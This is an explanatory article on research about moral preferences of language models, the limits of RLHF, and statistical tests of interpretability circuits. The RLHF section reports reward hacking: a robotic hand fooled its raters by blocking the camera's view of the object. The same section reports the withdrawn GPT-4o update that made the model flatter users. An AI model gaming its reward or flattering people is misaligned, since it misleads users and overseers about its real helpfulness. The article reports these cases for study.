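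A later review of psychological tests on language models, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), found that models tend to avoid harm and judge actions by their consequences, but that these tendencies do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It cites an experiment in which a model's moral justifications changed to suit the political identity mentioned in the prompt. The 2023 consistency measure could not have detected this, because all six forms of a question describe the same situation to the same respondent.

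A forum post, *Do No Harm Navigating and Nudging AI Moral Choices*, reports that Meta's Llama 3.3's answers shifted significantly when the questions focused on inaction instead of action. This is weaker evidence against stable beliefs, because many people think doing harm is morally different from allowing it.

The survey therefore supports claims about what the models tended to answer under fixed conditions, and "belief" is best read as shorthand for that tendency. A chatbot that regularly recommends one side of a contested question may still influence the people who ask for its advice, whether or not it believes anything.

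Researchers have since tested some of what the survey left out. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) added Chinese and asked four models to rank and debate options as well as choose one. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (Basu, Kolari and Yu, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, both in languages with a lot of training data and in languages with little, and used another language model to grade the answers on a five-point scale. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduced a benchmark that evaluates a model's reasoning about a moral problem as well as its answer. Grades like these can't be compared with the 2023 likelihoods, so they don't show whether today's leading models share the preferences of those four models from the 2023 survey.

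### The limits of training on human ratings

The survey by Casper and colleagues covers RLHF, the kind of training that the team suspected of producing those shared preferences. Its contribution statement lists Stephen Casper and Xander Davies as the central writers and organisers, Shi as one of 25 people who helped to write and plan the paper, and the other five authors as advisers. It does not identify which parts Shi worked on, so the survey's positions should be attributed to the group. The survey covers more than 250 papers, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post announcing it.

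RLHF has three steps. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The survey groups most of the problems it covers by these steps.

The ratings themselves can be wrong. In one experiment, people watched a two-dimensional picture of a robotic hand and rated how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because the raters couldn't distinguish this from reaching for it.

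The reward model can misrepresent the raters even if each of them judges well. In three studies, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model usually treats this disagreement as random error, so it reflects the majority's view.

The policy can then exaggerate that view, because reinforcement learning pushes it towards giving the highest-scoring answer nearly every time. If 60% of raters preferred one side of a moral question, the finished model might take that side in almost every reply. This could help explain why some commercial models chose one option so consistently in the ambiguous scenarios, but neither paper tested the idea.

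The survey calls a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require a method other than RLHF. The robotic hand is a tractable example, since a second camera angle might have exposed the trick. One fundamental problem is that people can't reliably judge difficult work. In another experiment, raters with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

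By this classification, 10 of the survey's 23 problems are fundamental, including four of the five that concern the reward model. The survey acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp, and it recommends combining RLHF with other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also lists details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. One is how the reward model handles disagreement among raters. An auditor who learned that it treats disagreement as error would know to check whether training had suppressed minority views. In the comments on another copy of the paper's announcement, a reader asked whether transparency matters more for RLHF than for other safety methods. A co-author replied that the main advantages of transparency are not unique to RLHF, although some items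 on the list are.

Later developments have eased one of the fundamental problems in some fields. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer or run the code, so training no longer has to depend on a person's judgement. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in 2025. This fits the survey's classification because the checks replace human ratings instead of improving them.

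The survey also warned that a model can learn to win approval without being more helpful, and an incident at OpenAI in April 2025 supports this. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. It later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

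## How did Shi and colleagues test whether circuits explain language models?

In 2024 Shi and colleagues published five statistical tests of whether a circuit has the properties researchers expect of one, and applied them to six circuits. The two that programmers had built into small models passed every strict test. The four that researchers had found in trained models each failed at least one, although all were far better than random parts of the model. Later studies support both findings but also suggest that a model can contain several different circuits for the same task.

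### The circuit hypothesis and activation patching

The circuit hypothesis is the claim that a language model carries out each of its abilities mainly through a small subnetwork. If it is correct, a researcher could explain an ability by studying a small part of the model, and a developer might improve the ability by changing that part. Shi and colleagues give truthfulness as an example of what developers might improve this way, which fits an aim Shi stated as a student.

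The team treats a model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word's information separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one is part of the input of the other. A circuit is a subset of the edges that connects the model's input to its output.

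One of the six circuits is for the greater-than task. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 73. The model's score is the probability it assigns to valid endings minus the probability it assigns to invalid ones.

A researcher who runs the circuit without the rest of the model has to choose what the nodes receive in place of the missing edges. The usual method is activation patching. The researcher first runs the full model on an altered prompt, in which 1973 becomes 1901, and stores every node's output. They then run the circuit on the original prompt and feed in the stored values wherever an edge is missing. Those values contain no information about the number 73, so if the circuit still avoids years before 1973, that information must have come through its own edges. Zero ablation, a cruder method, replaces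 the missing inputs with zeros.

Shi and colleagues measured faithfulness as the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the full model's, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit. They also knocked circuits out by running the model with only the edges outside the circuit.

### Three strict tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher keeps unless the data contradict it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues rejected a null hypothesis when the p-value was below 5%. In the three strict tests the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not contradict it. (The caption of the paper's results table says that a tick means a rejected null hypothesis, but in the text a tick means a pass.)

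The first strict test is equivalence. If a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, each should outscore the other about equally often. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

where Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random prompt, and ε is the tolerance. The team set ε to 0.1, so the circuit has to score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. This counts how often the circuit does better, but not by how much. A circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model would fail, and one with large errors in both directions could pass.

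The independence test examines the network that remains after the circuit is knocked out. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. If the remaining network still does better on the prompts where the full model does well, some of the relevant information must lie outside the circuit. The team measured this relationship with a statistic that also detects nonlinear patterns, and compared the result with what they got after shuffling the full model's scores.

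To test minimality, the team removed each edge of the circuit in turn and measured the average change in the score. To judge which changes were negligible, they added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were useless, and removed edges from those. They defined an edge as necessary if, more than 90% of the time, removing it changes the score more than removing a random added edge does. The circuit fails if they can reject this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for testing many edges.

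Two of the six circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a Transformer, the standard type of language model. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of a certain symbol. The correct circuit is known for both. The induction circuit continues a repeated phrase, such as completing a surname that appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function. The indirect-object circuit completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a pear to" with "Anna".

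| Circuit | How often it outscored the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (hard-coded) | Same scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing a proportion (hard-coded) | Same scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

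The hard-coded circuits serve as a check on only the independence and minimality tests. Their scores are exactly the same as their models' scores, so Δ is always zero. The team therefore could not run the equivalence test on these circuits and counted them as passing it by design.

The docstring result is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent. In the main text and the results table, the circuit passes the minimality test, but according to an appendix, only the induction and hard-coded circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges were distinguishable from the random ones. Either way, every discovered circuit that passed any strict test came from a toy model with two or four layers. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits came from GPT-2 small and failed all three strict tests.

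### Comparing circuits with random ones

A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still be informative. Shi and colleagues therefore added two flexible tests, in which they compared the candidate circuit with random ones. In these tests a circuit passes if the data reject the null hypothesis. For the sufficiency test it is

P(F(M, C*) < F(M, Cʳ)) ≤ q*

where F is the faithfulness score (lower is better), M is the model, C* is the candidate, Cʳ is a random circuit and q* is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The team used 100 random circuits and a threshold of 0.9. If the candidate had exactly a 90% chance of being more faithful than a random circuit, it would beat at least 95 of the 100 about 5.8% of the time, and at least 96 about 2.4% of the time. With a 5% significance level, it therefore has to beat at least 96.

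The two GPT-2 small circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% as many. Even large random circuits can be easy to beat, because they can easily miss an essential edge. If a task needs 20 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it will include all 20 only 12% of the time. The greater-than circuit passed this comparison although it outscored the full model on only 7% of prompts. Passing the sufficiency test is good evidence that researchers had found something real, but it does not show that the circuit reproduces the model.

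The partial necessity test compares the damage from knocking out the candidate circuit with the damage from knocking out a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits were drawn from edges outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model.

The team also found that for both circuits in GPT-2 small, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out just the circuit. This happened when they patched in values from altered prompts but not when they patched in zeros, so it seems to be a side effect of the patching method. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

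Finally, they removed edges from the circuits cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% in the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit sometimes became more faithful as they removed more edges, probably because it includes heads that work against the correct answer.

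### How much a pass or a failure shows

Failing a strict test is stronger evidence against a circuit than passing one is for it. The significance level limits how often an ideal circuit fails by chance, but the team did not study how often a flawed circuit passes, which could happen often with little data. For example, a circuit that outscores the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.18. If it outscores the model on 20 of 100 prompts, the p-value is far below 0.001 and it fails. The dataset for the induction circuit had only 40 text sequences, so passing the independence test is weak evidence that nothing relevant lies outside that circuit.

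Shi and colleagues also patched the circuits in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. They used zero ablation for the induction circuit, as its discoverers had done, and patched the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits with values from altered prompts. They called the induction circuit the closest to the ideal, but some of its advantage may come from the patching method, since they also reported that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental setup.

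To make such checks easier, the team released a software package called circuitry. A user specifies the edges of a circuit, a patching method and a dataset. The package can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Shi presented the work in an invited talk at a NeurIPS workshop on causality and large models in December 2024.

### Whether a task has only one circuit

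Researchers usually refer to "the" circuit for a task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that they assume the circuit is unique without saying so. In networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, the study found several that reproduced the same behaviour.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both gave the right name every time. For the docstring task, two circuits with accuracies of 98.9% and 100% overlapped by 11%.

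Either circuit might still fail Shi and colleagues' strict tests, because accuracy is an easier standard than equivalence. To be accurate, a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. The two circuits may also be less separate than their small overlap suggests, since the few edges they share may be especially important. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit, the rest of the model was right only about 46% of the time, close to guessing, even though it still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges.

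The same study shows a weakness in testing edges one at a time. It identified three edges that, when run alone, gave the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who removed only one edge at a time would have judged all three unnecessary. Shi and colleagues' minimality test has the same weakness, although their cumulative removals partly make up for it.

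In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges but appeared to do the same computation. Edges shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. But Chen and colleagues found almost no edges common to all 20 of their searches. They used other tasks and a stricter definition of shared edges, which may explain the difference.

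The number of alternatives may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons (the individual units in MLP layers) in models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

These results mean that even if a circuit passes the minimality test because it has no unnecessary edges, other circuits may also work, and one of them may be smaller. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes a circuit in which every component is needed from the smallest possible circuit. Shi and colleagues test for the first property.

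Redundancy also complicates the independence test. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other components may compensate when a researcher removes a circuit. The remaining network could then still do the task, even though the model normally uses the circuit. The model is known to have such backup heads for the indirect-object task, so redundancy may partly explain why that circuit failed the independence test.

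### Whether circuits are stable

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that others had already found, taking each as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out this limit and study whether repeating the discovery would produce the same circuit. They drew 100 random samples from each dataset and used each sample to search for a circuit. On average, two circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.561, where 1 means identical edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

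The choice of method also affected which circuit was found. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one combination of settings for the greater-than task gave a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.086. This supports Shi and colleagues' warning about the experimental setup and extends it from evaluating circuits to discovering them.

Some of the instability may come from treating several tasks as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual practice of averaging over all the examples of a task and returning one circuit, without checking whether the model handles them all the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts with different templates activate different circuits. It also introduces a discovery method whose results vary less when the sample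 changes, so better methods can remove part of the instability.

### Whether faithfulness scores pick the better circuit

The sufficiency test relies on faithfulness scores to decide which of two circuits is better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often such scores are wrong. They altered published circuits, keeping the number of edges the same, and compared the circuits' faithfulness scores with their performance on new prompts. For the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when they patched with values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they patched with zeros. In the zero-patching errors, the higher-scoring circuit performed about 26 percentage points worse on average.

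Geng and colleagues also measured performance on new prompts by patching with values from other prompts, which may have favored that method. The result is still a reason for caution about the induction circuit, for which Shi and colleagues used zeros. It casts less doubt on the finding that discovered circuits beat random ones, because a random circuit usually differs from the candidate much more than these altered versions differed from one another.

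A circuit's score also depends on which edges a researcher keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, including edges the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Shi and colleagues defined circuits by their edges, which avoids this inflation.

Benchmarks for circuit discovery confirm that the methods find something real. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

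f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly a network prefers the right answer, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit that matches the model has an f of 1. The benchmark measures how far f is from 1 at many circuit sizes, so that a method's rating does not depend on one choice of size, and a perfect result is 0. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. On difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits 0.74. Researchers used the benchmark for a joint competition in 2025, and its leaderboard remains open to new methods (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)).

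### The right level of detail

In a Bluesky summary of the paper, Shi asked how fine-grained circuits should be. The 2024 tests used whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, but a researcher could also use single neurons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared these two levels in five models and six tasks and found problems with both. With whole heads and layers, typically 88.6% of the components in one example's circuit also belonged to the whole task's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a second discovery method. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but the typical overlap between an example's circuit and the task's was only 3.9%.

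This adds a requirement that Shi and colleagues did not test. All five of their tests use one task at a time, so a circuit made of parts the model needs for almost everything could pass the partial necessity test. Comparing the damage across several tasks would reveal this problem. Li and Subramani also have preliminary evidence that the problem remains when circuits are made of features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

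Newer tools rely less on any single result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and evaluating circuits, has six kinds of check, including one for stability across samples, and reports results for several patching methods. Researchers also often try many circuits and look at the results as they go, which makes an ordinary p-value invalid. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides measures of uncertainty that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, and presents this as a complement to Shi and colleagues' tests.
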